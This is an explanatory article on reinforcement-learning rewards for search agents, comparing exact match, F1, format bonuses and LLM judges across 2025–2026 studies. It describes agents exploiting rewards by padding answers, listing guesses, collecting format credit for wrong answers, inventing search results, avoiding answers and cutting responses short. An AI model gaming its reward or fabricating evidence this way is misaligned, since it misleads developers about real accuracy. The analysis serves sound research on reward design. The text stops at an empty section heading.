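# Do search agents trained on answer rewards generalise beyond the reward?

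## What is an outcome-rewarded search agent, and how is it trained?

A search agent is a language model that alternates between writing search queries, reading the results and reasoning before giving an answer. A chatbot without tools can draw only on its parametric memory, which is what it can answer from its weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, an older technique, a program runs one search on the user's question and pastes the results into the prompt. A search agent writes its own queries and decides when to stop.

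Developers can train such an agent to imitate transcripts of good searches, but those transcripts are expensive to produce. From early 2025, several research groups turned to reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the text of higher-scoring attempts more probable. In the simplest arrangement, called an outcome reward, the program scores only the final answer. A process reward scores intermediate steps, for example by rating how useful one search was. Outcome rewards are attractive because they need only questions with known answers, and the field already had large collections of those.

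A score computed from a few words of answer is a crude measure of good research. Training raises the score, but researchers have to measure separately whether the agent also gets better at finding things out, and whether the improvement holds when the questions, documents or scoring rules change. Most of the controlled evidence comes from 2025 and 2026 studies of open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Commercial agents are probably much larger, and their makers publish little about them. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) noted in *DeepResearcher* that OpenAI had acknowledged using reinforcement learning for its Deep Research agent but had not disclosed the method.

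### One question, step by step

A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, from the prompt to the final answer or the cut-off. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a rollout for the question "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" The reference answer is McComb, Mississippi. Researchers call this a two-hop question because the agent must identify the singer before it can look up the birthplace.

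The prompt instructs the model to put its reasoning, queries and answer inside three different pairs of tags. The model, a trained version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, first restates what it needs to find and then writes the query "Curious fragrance information". As soon as the query's closing tag appears, the surrounding program halts generation, sends the query to a search engine that covers a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and appends the top passages to the text. One of them mentions Britney Spears. The model then continues from the extended text and writes a second query, "Britney Spears birthplace", which returns a passage with the town and the state. As Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, one search is not enough for questions like this because the second query has to contain a name that the first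 passage supplies.

At this point the agent has everything it needs. It searches once more all the same, for "McComb, Mississippi location", and then answers correctly. Jin and colleagues read the third search as self-verification. The reasoning text just before it looks more muddled than that, since the model writes there that it still has to find out which city and state McComb, Mississippi is. For an outcome reward the difference is immaterial. The rollout scores 1 with the third search or without it, and a lucky guess with no search at all would have scored 1 too. (For comparison, a model that Jin and colleagues trained from the same base without a search engine decided that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".)

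Every rollout also has a limit. Search-R1 allows four actions. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a stock sentence telling it to rethink and counts that as one of the four. Jayadas and colleagues allow ten turns and 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). These limits matter because a rollout without an answer scores zero. Before training had much effect, 72 to 75% of rollouts from the 0.8-billion-parameter model that Jayadas and colleagues trained contained no valid answer, so much of what a small agent can learn at first is to finish with one.

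### Why retrieved text stays out of the loss

The model wrote some of the tokens in a finished rollout, and the search engine supplied the rest. Training minimises a loss, which here makes each token more or less probable depending on how well the rollout scored. If the loss covered every token, a successful rollout about Curious would train the model to recite an encyclopaedia entry on perfume. The model didn't choose those words, and reproducing them has nothing to do with searching well.

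Training code therefore uses loss masking, which multiplies each token's contribution to the loss by 1 if the model wrote it and by 0 if it came from the search engine. The retrieved passages are no longer training targets, but they stay in the context, so the probability of everything the model writes afterwards still depends on them.

Jin and colleagues tested the mask by training the same models with and without it. Across seven question-answering datasets, the 7-billion-parameter agent trained with the mask averaged 43.1% exactly right answers, and the one trained without it averaged 34.3%. For the 3-billion-parameter agents, the averages were 30.3% with the mask and 26.2% without. The smaller agent did slightly better without the mask on two difficult datasets, but on one of them, the 125-question Bamboogle, the difference was two questions. The other early recipes also use the mask,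 so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

### Three ways to score an answer

The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides the rewards for such agents into fixed rules and judgements by another language model. The two most common rules start by normalising the text, for instance by lowercasing it and removing punctuation.

Exact match (EM) is 1 if the normalised answer equals a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 allows for partial overlap. It is the harmonic mean of word precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and word recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer), which simplifies to

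F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

If an agent answers "Barack Hussein Obama" and the reference is "Barack Obama", the answer has three words, the reference has two, and they share two, so F1 is (2 × 2)/(3 + 2) = 4/5. If the agent answers "June 5 1982" and the reference is "June 4 1982", each has three words and they share two, so F1 is 4/6.

| Agent's answer | Reference | Is it right? | EM | F1 |
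|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Hussein Obama | Barack Obama | yes | 0 | 0.8 |
| June 5 1982 | June 4 1982 | no | 0 | 0.67 |
| McComb | McComb, Mississippi | in part | 0 | 0.67 |
| Houston | McComb, Mississippi | no | 0 | 0 |

Exact match (EM) marks a correct answer wrong if it differs from the reference only by a middle name. F1 gives that answer most of the credit, but it can score a wrong date almost as high, and the same as an answer that gives the right town but omits the state. This happens because F1 weights all words equally, even though a single wrong digit can make a date wrong.

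The alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is correct given the question and the reference. In *ReSearch*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) instruct the judge to accept any answer with the same meaning as a reference, and to write out a rationale before the verdict. The choice of scorer can change a result a lot. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, one of their 7-billion-parameter agents scored 43.5% by exact match and 63.6% by the judge. Some of that 20-point gap must come from correct answers worded differently from the reference, and some may come from the judge being too lenient, but the two totals alone don't show how much each contributes.

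The early recipes used judges only for evaluation and trained on the cheaper string rules. A judge can also supply the training reward, as in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025). The paper reports that an inexpensive judge and a stronger one from the same family agreed on 97.62% of 1,176 answers. A manual review of the 28 disagreements found the inexpensive judge wrong in 15 cases and the stronger one in 13. This suggests that the inexpensive judge loses little accuracy, though the comparison misses answers that both judges graded wrongly.

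### From scores to an update

A score of 1 means little by itself, because the question may have been easy. The training algorithm needs to know whether a rollout did better or worse than the model usually does on that question. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm in this literature, finds out by sampling several rollouts for the same question and comparing them with one another. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model as a rule for choosing the next token.) The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

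A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

Suppose five rollouts earn the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.2 and the population standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2 and each of the others has −0.5. The update makes the text that the model wrote in the first rollout more probable and the text it wrote in the other four less probable. All the model's tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so in the McComb example the needless third search would get the same advantage as the two useful ones.

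Now suppose that all five answers score 0. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes no learning signal. Five perfect scores have the same effect. A weak model trained with exact match usually gets all zeros. Early in the training runs of Jayadas and colleagues, 4.5 to 4.8% of rollouts matched exactly. If all questions were equally hard, about 79% of groups of five would then consist entirely of zeros. Questions differ in difficulty, so the real share was presumably higher, but this is an estimate because they did not log it.

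Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. If one rollout in five gives the wrong date from the table and scores 0.67 while the others score 0, its advantage is 2, the same as if it had been right. If the group also contains a correct answer, so that the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0, 0 and 0, the wrong date still has a positive advantage of about 0.8. Only the ranking and relative spacing within a group matter, so a small amount of undeserved credit can affect training as strongly as a large amount of deserved credit when no other rollout in the group scores higher.

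Two parts of the algorithm keep the model from changing too much. The first compares each rollout's probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that produced it, and stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. The second subtracts a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that Jin and colleagues use by default, also limits the ratio but estimates the expected reward with a second trained network instead of a group average.

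### The first recipes

Four systems from 2025 set the pattern for most later work: the three already mentioned and *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). All four include a Qwen2.5 model with about 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also trained one with 32 billion, and Jin and colleagues one with 14 billion. The training questions come from public datasets: Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where one document usually holds the answer, and HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, where the agent has to combine several documents.

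| Recipe | Training questions | Search environment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, Jin and colleagues | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | Wikipedia, 2018 copy | EM |
| R1-Searcher, Song and colleagues | 8,148 from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, after a warm-up on 350 | Wikipedia, 2019 copy | Warm-up: 0.5 for searching, 0.5 for correct format. Then F1, minus 2 for bad format |
| ReSearch, Chen and colleagues | 19,938 from MuSiQue | Wikipedia, 2018 copy | F1, or 0.1 if F1 is zero and the format is correct |
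| DeepResearcher, Zheng and colleagues | 80,000 from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA | Live web | F1, or −1 for bad format |

Only Search-R1 uses a pure outcome reward. The others add a format term, so that the program can find the queries and the answer in the text. Song and colleagues call all of R1-Searcher outcome-based, but its warm-up stage rewards the model for searching, regardless of its answer, which is closer to a process reward. This stage is meant to get the model to use the search tool at all before its answers are rewarded.

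ReSearch gives a wrong but well-formed answer a reward of 0.1, compared with a full mark of 1. Under the calculation in the previous section, even this small reward can produce a large advantage. If one rollout in a group of five is wrong but well formed and the other four are wrong and malformed, the well-formed one has an advantage of 2. Early in training, this may be what a developer wants, since an agent must learn to close its answer tag before it can earn a higher reward.

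Zheng and colleagues gave the most thought to what a model would learn from its training questions. A language model has probably seen many public quiz questions during its original training, and if it can answer from memory, it can earn the outcome reward without searching. So before training the model to search, they had it respond to each question ten times without search, and discarded the question if any response contained the right answer. Three quarters of the remaining 80,000 questions were multi-hop.

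### Reward exploitation, overfitting and collapse

All of these rewards measure agreement between two short strings, but the developer wants a correct answer, and often also one that rests on evidence the agent found. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It distinguishes a proxy reward, which training optimises, from the true reward, which expresses what the designer cares about. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

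This condition is very hard to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that choose their actions with some randomness, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. (Non-trivial unhackable pairs do exist for finite sets of policies.) Taken literally, this means that practically every useful reward for a search agent is hackable. The theorem does not show whether a given training run will end up near the policies on which the two rewards disagree.

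*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later defined reward hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. For a search agent, the obvious base policy is the model before reinforcement learning. An agent that earns more true reward than this model is not hacking under the definition, even if most of its gain in measured reward comes from wrong answers. Suppose its mean F1 rises by 0.3, with 0.1 from correct answers and 0.2 from plausible dates with one wrong number. The agent has improved, but anyone relying on F1 would overestimate the improvement threefold.

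A looser notion, reward exploitation, is more useful for judging how much real improvement a rise in reward reflects. Reward exploitation is behaviour that raises the training reward without raising the quality the reward is meant to measure. The term describes particular behaviours, so an agent can exploit its reward on some questions while getting better at others.

Overfitting is different from exploiting the scorer. An overfitted agent has learned things that hold only for its training questions, such as their answers. It answers those questions correctly, and the scorer correctly accepts its answers, but its score drops on new questions. An exploit like the near-miss date also works on new questions, as long as the scorer stays the same. Testing on new questions therefore reveals overfitting but can miss exploitation, which takes a different scorer or a human reader to find.

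Training collapse is easier to recognise because the reward falls. In Jin and colleagues' runs, GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its reward fell after many steps while PPO stayed stable. The choice of reward can also affect stability. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) found training on F1 markedly less stable than training on EM. Cases where answers get worse while the reward holds steady or rises are more confusing, and they count as exploitation.

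### Curves and test sets

Researchers track a training run with two plots. The training curve shows the mean reward on training questions over training steps. The validation curve shows the mean score on questions withheld from training, usually drawn from the same datasets and scored in the same way. Chen and colleagues, for example, scored their agent every ten steps on 100 random questions from MuSiQue's development set. With a sample that small, the mean can differ by several points from its value on the full set by chance. And because the validation questions share their source and scorer with the training questions, both curves can rise whether the agent is getting better at finding answers or is exploiting quirks of the datasets or the scorer.

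A held-out benchmark is a test set not used in training, but how much it differs from the training setup varies widely. ReSearch trains on questions from MuSiQue and holds out HotpotQA, while Search-R1 does the reverse. When Chen and colleagues test ReSearch on HotpotQA, the dataset and its questions are new to the agent, but it searches the same 2018 Wikipedia with the same retrieval software as in training. For Bamboogle, Song and colleagues also replaced the local Wikipedia index with Google, so the documents and the search tool changed along with the questions. Other tests change the scorer, or use questions written after a certain date. A gain on a held-out benchmark is evidence mainly about generalisation to whatever changed from training.

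## How can an agent score higher without answering better?

Exact match, F1 and similar rules score only the answer string, so an agent can raise its score by changing how it writes its answer, without finding out anything new. Rules that give credit for matching words and penalise other words only lightly favour long answers and lists of guesses. With a bonus for correct format, a wrong answer scores higher than no answer. Training can also push an agent to stop answering altogether, but this lowers its reward, so it needs a different explanation.

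### Padding and lists of candidates

The earlier question about the singer behind Curious has the reference answer "McComb, Mississippi". Besides EM and F1, researchers use word recall alone and cover exact match, which is 1 if the whole reference occurs anywhere in the answer. These four rules give very different scores to a hedged answer.

| Agent's answer | Word recall | Cover exact match | F1 | EM |
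|---|---|---|---|---|
| McComb, Mississippi | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Houston, New Orleans or McComb, Mississippi | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A 40-word paragraph that mentions McComb, Mississippi once | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Extra words can never lower word recall, so an agent trained on recall alone scores best by writing as much as it can. In *MaskSearch*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, and its answers grew much longer and filled with irrelevant material. An LLM judge rated them well below those of agents trained on other rewards.

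Wu and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for length. It starts once the answer is more than eight times as long as the reference, grows by 0.2 with each further doubling, and stops growing at 0.8. Measured in words, a two-word reference allows the agent 16 words without penalty, enough for eight two-word guesses. The answers got much shorter, but the agent began listing candidates within the limit. Wu and colleagues eventually trained with a judge instead of a string rule. They still used word recall for their main test results, which makes it hard to compare agents that write different amounts.

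Substring matching has the same weakness. When Song and colleagues trained R1-Searcher with this rule, called cover exact match, as the reward, the model often wrote long answers that surrounded the correct one with extraneous information. The final test scores show this only weakly. On HotpotQA, the agent trained on cover exact match scored 65.0% by that rule and 53.4% by EM. That gap of 11.6 points compares with 7.4 for an agent trained on F1, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA the F1-trained agent had the slightly wider gap. Song and colleagues also penalised anything but a short answer inside the answer tags, which may have suppressed most of the padding by the end of training.

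Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) describe similar behaviour in *ZeroSearch* under a reward they call exact match (EM). In preliminary experiments, the model wrote excessively long answers to raise its chances of including the right one. This is puzzling, because EM as defined for their tests scores such an answer 0. Perhaps the training reward was really a substring rule, or perhaps the long answers had another cause. They give no numbers for these experiments, and they switched the reward to F1.

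F1 penalises extra words, but an agent can still raise its expected score by hedging. Suppose it has k equally likely candidate answers of the same length, with no words in common, and one of them is right. If it picks one, its expected F1 is 1/k. If it lists them all without any connecting words, its F1 is 2/(k + 1). With two candidates, guessing scores 0.5 on average and listing scores 0.67; with five, guessing scores 0.2 and listing 0.33. With two candidates, the agent should commit to one only if it thinks that one is more than two-thirds likely to be right. Under EM, a list always scores 0, so the agent does best to commit to its likeliest candidate.

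In practice, F1 seems to lengthen answers only slightly. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues report that over the first 250 steps, answers averaged 2.85 words under F1 and 2.42 under EM (assuming the lengths are in words). The 90th percentile was 4 under F1 and 3 under EM. The extra length, about half a word, could come from middle names and units as easily as from second guesses.

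### Rewards for correct format

A model that has not yet learned to use the answer tags earns nothing under any of these rules, however good its research, so many recipes add a reward for format. *Search-P1* (2026) compared a soft format reward, a strict one that gave zero for any violation, and no format reward. Training converged much faster with the soft reward. With the strict one, the model made so many formatting errors that its early rewards were close to zero.

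The side effect is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong but well-formed answer earns 0.1, and any other wrong answer earns 0. At some point in training, 20% of the agent's answers are correct and 60% are well formed, including all the correct ones. The mean reward is

0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.24.

Later, all the answers are well formed, but still only 20% are correct. The mean reward is now

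0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

The training curve has risen by a sixth, but the agent answers exactly as many questions correctly as before. A developer who attributed the whole rise to better accuracy would expect about four more correct answers per hundred questions.

A format reward this small can add at most 0.08 to the mean reward if accuracy stays at 20%. Once every answer is well formed, any further rise must come from something else. The learning signal also disappears when every rollout in a GRPO group scores 0.1, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within the group.

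A larger format reward distorts the reward curve more. Wu and colleagues gave format half of the total reward, so a well-formed wrong answer earned 0.5. *HiPRAG* (2025) sets the format weight at 0.2 and argues against going much higher, because an agent could then collect the format reward with a single well-formatted step, no search and a wrong answer. It does not report a run in which this happened.

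*QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes a search agent for medical questions, reports a run in which every rollout's reward included a format score. Format improved steadily while correctness went up and down without a clear trend, even though format made up only a small part of the total reward. In a second run, the agent received the format score only when its answer was correct, and format and correctness rose together. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning will always exploit the weakest signal in a reward. Two runs can't support "always", but the mechanism is plausible. When no rollout answers a question correctly, an unconditional format score is the only part of the reward that differs between rollouts, so it alone determines the update.

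The following table applies the three designs to the agent from the example, whose accuracy stays at 20%.

| Reward | Mean when 60% are well formed | Mean when 100% are well formed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct, 0.1 if wrong but well formed | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 for a correct answer plus 0.5 for format | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 if correct, plus 0.1 for format only if correct | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Giving the format reward only for correct answers prevents an agent from raising its score through formatting alone. But a model that rarely answers correctly would then get almost no format reward, which *Search-P1* found so useful for models just starting to learn.

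Some recipes subtract points for bad format instead of adding points for good format. Song and colleagues tightened their format rules several times as new problems appeared. Some agents had written the document tags themselves and filled them with invented search results, without sending a query. A Llama model that had skipped the warm-up stage answered directly without searching. A pure outcome reward penalises neither habit if the answer is correct. In late training, a Qwen model sometimes wrote nonsense when the recipe did not penalise drift from the starting model. This looks more like instability than exploitation, since nonsense gets no reward.

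The final version of R1-Searcher subtracts 2 for wrong or missing tags, garbled text or invented search results. It does not penalise answering without a search, and relies on the warm-up stage to prevent that. *SimpleDeepSearcher* (2025) uses the same penalty for invented search results, gibberish, missing answers, and excessive searching or reasoning. Avoiding these large penalties raises the training curve just as earning a bonus would. If violations fall from 10% of rollouts to none, the mean reward rises by 0.2, even if all the repaired rollouts still give wrong answers.

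### Three rewards for the same small model

To find out how much the choice of reward matters, Jayadas and colleagues trained the same 0.8-billion-parameter model on three rewards and kept everything else the same. The first was plain EM ("EM-only"), and the second was plain F1 ("F1-only"). The third, "F1+format", followed ReSearch in replacing an F1 of zero with 0.1 if the rollout was well formed. They trained with GRPO on questions from MuSiQue and repeated each run with three random seeds, 42 to 44. The seed determines the question order and the sampling of rollouts, so the three runs with each seed used the same questions in the same order. The budget for rented computers limited the runs to 180, 230 and 312 steps, and only the runs with seed 44 covered the whole training set.

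| Reward | Peak training reward, seed 44 | Peak training EM, seed 44 | Held-out EM, mean of three seeds | Multi-hop test rollouts aborted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-only | 0.216 | 21.6% | 0.271 | 22.8% |
| F1-only | 0.314 | 21.9% | 0.305 | 12.7% |
| F1+format | 0.358 | 20.5% | 0.307 | 5.0% |

At seed 44, F1+format reached the highest training reward and the lowest training EM. This reversal may be chance, because the three EM rates differ by only 1.4 percentage points. Each training step covers 320 rollouts, so if the peaks come from single steps, an EM rate of around 21% has a standard error of more than two points. The more robust finding is that the peak rewards differ by a factor of 1.7 while the EM rates are practically the same. Choosing between these runs by training reward would therefore mean choosing by how generously each rule scores wrong answers.

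In the first stretch of training, all three agents matched the reference in 4.5 to 4.8% of rollouts, but their mean rewards were 0.045 for EM-only, 0.072 for F1-only and 0.113 for F1+format. By Jayadas and colleagues' own definitions, formatting can explain only the difference between F1-only and F1+format, although they attribute the whole spread to it. The difference between EM-only and F1-only must come mostly from partial word overlap, because F1-only doesn't reward formatting.

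For the held-out comparison, they scored the best checkpoint of each run up to step 180 on seven test sets, six of them from datasets the agent had not trained on. They used the same test questions to pick the checkpoints, which inflates all the scores somewhat. EM-only came last at every seed, even though EM was also the test metric. Its mean EM was 0.271, compared with 0.305 for F1-only and 0.307 for F1+format. It also came last by F1 and by substring accuracy, so the choice of test metric doesn't explain the result.

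Part of EM-only's deficit comes from rollouts that never produced an answer. On the four multi-hop test sets, 22.8% of its rollouts ran out of turns or ended without a readable answer, which scores zero. When EM-only did finish after two searches, the number at which all three agents were most successful, it was right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for F1-only and 34.1% for F1+format. This comparison somewhat favours EM-only, since the rollouts it failed to finish were probably on harder questions. Still, it doesn't seem to be worse than the other two at reading evidence.

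The three rules differ in how much they reward an agent for finishing. Under EM, a wrong answer and an unfinished rollout both score 0, so finishing helps only if the answer is exactly right. Under F1, a wrong answer often shares a word with the reference, so finishing earns a little on average. F1+format gives at least 0.1 for any well-formed answer. Abort rates are highest under EM, lower under F1 and lowest under F1+format. By the end of seed 44, the share of training rollouts without a valid answer had dropped from 72% to 1% for both F1 rewards, but only to 37% for EM-only.

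F1+format aborted less than half as many rollouts as F1-only, but their held-out scores were nearly identical. At seed 42, which Jayadas and colleagues examined more closely, F1+format gave a valid answer to 98.2% of the test questions and F1-only to 89.3%. Despite this 8.9-point difference, F1+format's EM was only 0.9 points higher, and at seed 44 F1-only had the higher EM. Most of the additional answers must have been wrong, as in the example with the 0.1 reward.

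Jayadas and colleagues suspect that EM-only also learns less per step because so many of its groups consist entirely of zeros. EM-only did have the smallest gradients (a measure of how strongly each batch pushes on the weights) at every seed, but this evidence is indirect. They note that sampling more than five rollouts per question might help as much as a more generous reward.

Three seeds give only limited evidence for the ranking. If the reward made no difference, EM-only would come last with all three seeds with a probability of 1/27, or about 4%. The probability that any one of the three rewards would come last every time is 3/27, or about 11%, which is the better figure to use without a prior reason to suspect EM. The ranking also depends on the cut-off at step 180, as EM-only may just improve more slowly at first. With seed 44, it scored 0.249 at step 180 but 0.318 by step 310, ahead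 of F1+format (0.309) and behind F1-only (0.352).

### When the agent stops answering

Xu and colleagues got the opposite result with larger models. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using PPO and the Search-R1 setup. Training on F1 was unstable, and both models scored lower than when trained on EM, even when measured by F1.

Xu and colleagues traced the fall in training score to agents answering fewer questions, which they call answer avoidance. They split the score into the share of questions answered and the accuracy on those questions, and found that the share fell sharply while the accuracy stayed fairly stable. If an agent scores 0.45 on the questions it answers, and its answer rate falls from 100% to 40%, its mean reward falls from 0.45 to 0.18.

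Answer avoidance counts as a collapse rather than reward exploitation because an exploit raises the training reward, while a missing answer scores 0, the lowest possible F1.

Not answering could become an exploit under a different reward. If a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point and a missing one scored 0, an agent that was right less than half the time would score higher by not answering. Neither F1 nor EM in its usual form scores answers this way.

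Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to missing and wrong answers both scoring zero, which lets the agent avoid complicated reasoning without penalty. This helps to explain why an agent that has begun to leave out answers doesn't recover. It doesn't explain why training collapsed with F1 but not with EM, because EM gives missing and wrong answers the same score more often than F1 does. By this reasoning, EM should be more prone to collapse, as it was for Jayadas and colleagues.

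The remedy was simple. Xu and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from a rollout's reward if it contained no search and another 0.1 if it contained no answer:

R = F1 − 0.1 × [no search] − 0.1 × [no answer],

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer is now worth more than silence. With this reward, which they call F1+, answer avoidance disappeared, and the scores overtook those from EM training. The table gives averages over seven test sets.

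| Training reward | 7B, tested by EM | 7B, tested by F1 | 3B, tested by EM | 3B, tested by F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| EM | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1+ | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The comparison between EM and F1+ isn't quite fair, because Xu and colleagues did not train on EM with the penalties that F1+ includes. Some of the advantage of F1+ may therefore come from the penalties rather than from F1. Other results in the paper also suggest this. When they replaced PPO with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, plain EM reached 0.437 for the 7B model and 0.328 for the 3B model, while F1+ reached 0.442 and 0.331. Those differences are too small to favour either reward.

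The paper also describes a collapse that began with the agent's reasoning. The original Search-R1 prompt requires the model to reason between "think" tags whenever it gets new information. In runs with this prompt and an EM reward, the model produced more and more of these tags, many of them empty or repetitive, before its performance collapsed. Before one collapse, the number of tags in a rollout correlated with the rollout's reward at 0.43, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. A shorter prompt that doesn't require explicit reasoning prevented the build-up of tags and raised the 7B model's average from 0.403 to 0.422.

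Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had found a shortcut, in which it stacked up tags because tags went along with reward. EM doesn't pay for tags, so this could only be a mistake in assigning credit: if successful rollouts happen to contain many tags, the update makes tags more probable along with everything else in those rollouts. A correlation of 0.43 fits this account but doesn't establish it. One of the collapsed rollouts shows what the end state looked like. Asked when the first Curious George book came out, the model retrieves a passage that gives the year as 1941. It then repeats "1941" inside one pair of tags after another, but never puts it between answer tags. (The reference answer is 1939, so it would have scored 0 either way.)

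Penalties can also cause problems when they apply to something the agent needs to do. *PiCA* (2026) added a small penalty for every search to an F1 reward, to discourage long, inefficient rollouts. This sped up training for about 40 steps, but then the model began cutting its responses short to reduce the penalty, a behaviour the paper calls length hacking. The penalties in F1+ give the agent no reason to cut useful work, because it avoids them by searching once and answering once. However, it could still do this with a pointless search and a guess.

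### Does EM or F1 make the better reward?

Three studies have compared the two rewards directly. The scores below are EM on each study's own test sets, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Study | Model and algorithm | Training questions | Penalty for no answer | Trained on EM | Trained on F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 7B, Reinforce++ | HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, hard questions only | −2 | 36.3% | 53.0% |
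| Jayadas and colleagues | 0.8B, GRPO | MuSiQue | none | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | 7B, PPO | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | none | 42.2% | 39.1% |

Song and colleagues found the largest difference, but its size varied greatly by dataset. On HotpotQA, the EM-trained agent scored 55.0% and the F1-trained one 58.0%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the scores were 29.0% and 55.4%, although both agents had trained on questions from that dataset. The EM-trained agent also scored 29.0% by cover exact match and 30.0% by F1 there, so hardly any of its other answers contained even part of the reference. Differences in wording therefore don't explain the gap, and the agent must have either given unrelated answers to most of these questions or not answered them. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to EM's strictness, but a failure confined to some datasets could also come from one run going wrong.

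The comparison also changes the reward scale as well as the matching rule. The EM reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, whereas F1 ran from 0 to 1. The format penalty was 2 in both cases, so relative to the gap between a correct and a wrong answer, it was twice as large under F1. The F1-trained agent therefore had a relatively stronger incentive to produce well-formed answers.

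The disagreement may come from how often the model matches the reference exactly at the start of training. The model used by Jayadas and colleagues did so in fewer than 5% of rollouts. Song and colleagues selected questions that an existing 7B model needed at least ten attempts to get right. In both cases, EM would have given most early rollouts the same score, while F1 could still distinguish between them. Xu and colleagues trained on the ordinary mix of questions, including many from Natural Questions that need only one document, so their models probably earned exact matches much more often. If this is right, F1 helps most when the questions are hard for the model, and its advantage should shrink as the model improves.

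The algorithm may matter too, since GRPO, unlike PPO, learns only from differences within a group. But Xu and colleagues also trained with GRPO on EM, and despite frequent collapses, the 7B model reached 0.433 and the 3B model 0.315, both higher than with PPO on EM. So GRPO by itself doesn't make EM a bad reward, at least for models of those sizes on those questions.

A penalty for missing answers could explain why some of the results differ, because it prevents the collapse that Xu and colleagues saw when they trained on F1. R1-Searcher has such a penalty, and so does DeepResearcher, which Zheng and colleagues trained successfully on F1. But F1 training doesn't always need one. The F1-only agents of Jayadas and colleagues had no penalty, and they learned to answer more often during training. Sun and colleagues trained 3B and 7B models on F1 without a format term, and found that the models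 still consistently produced well-formed responses. Jayadas and colleagues conclude that the result depends on whether agents start to avoid answering, and that nobody yet knows what triggers this.

Settling the question would require training the same model on EM and on F1, each with and without a penalty for missing answers, on easy and hard questions, with several seeds. None of the three studies comes close, and only Jayadas and colleagues report results for more than one seed. Their model was also the smallest, and they say the ranking might change at 2 billion parameters or more.

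## Does an LLM judge make the reward harder to exploit?

An LLM judge compares meaning rather than matching words, so it can deny credit for a nearly correct date and give credit for a correct answer that is worded differently. But judges also make mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit those too during reinforcement learning. The evidence from search agents so far favours judges. The clearest cases of models exploiting a judge come from mathematics, medicine and instruction following.

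### What a judge repairs

In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues compared F1 with the verdicts of a judge, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, on 1,176 answers. They found that F1 scored some correct answers too low and some wrong answers too high.

| Reference | Agent's answer | Is it right? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | no | 0.67 |
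| Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | no | 0.67 |
| 2ℤ (the even integers) | ℤ₂ (the integers modulo 2) | no | 1 |
| 1472 km | 1,472 kilometres | yes | 0 |
| 2 | Second | yes | 0 |
| the Trojan side | Trojans | yes | 0 |

The birthday with the wrong day earns undeserved credit, while "1,472 kilometres" gets zero, the same as no answer, even though the length is correct. A judge corrects both mistakes if it checks the day of the month and recognises the same length in two notations.

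Better string handling would fix some of these cases without a judge. Wan and colleagues also list an F1 of zero for "56,000" against the reference "56000", although their normalisation removes punctuation. Deleting the comma would have produced a perfect match, so their program probably split the number in two. Better string handling wouldn't help with "Trojans", however, or with a wrong digit in a date. The paper lists examples of F1's failures but doesn't count them, so it's hard to tell how often they occur.

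### Training on verdicts instead of word overlap

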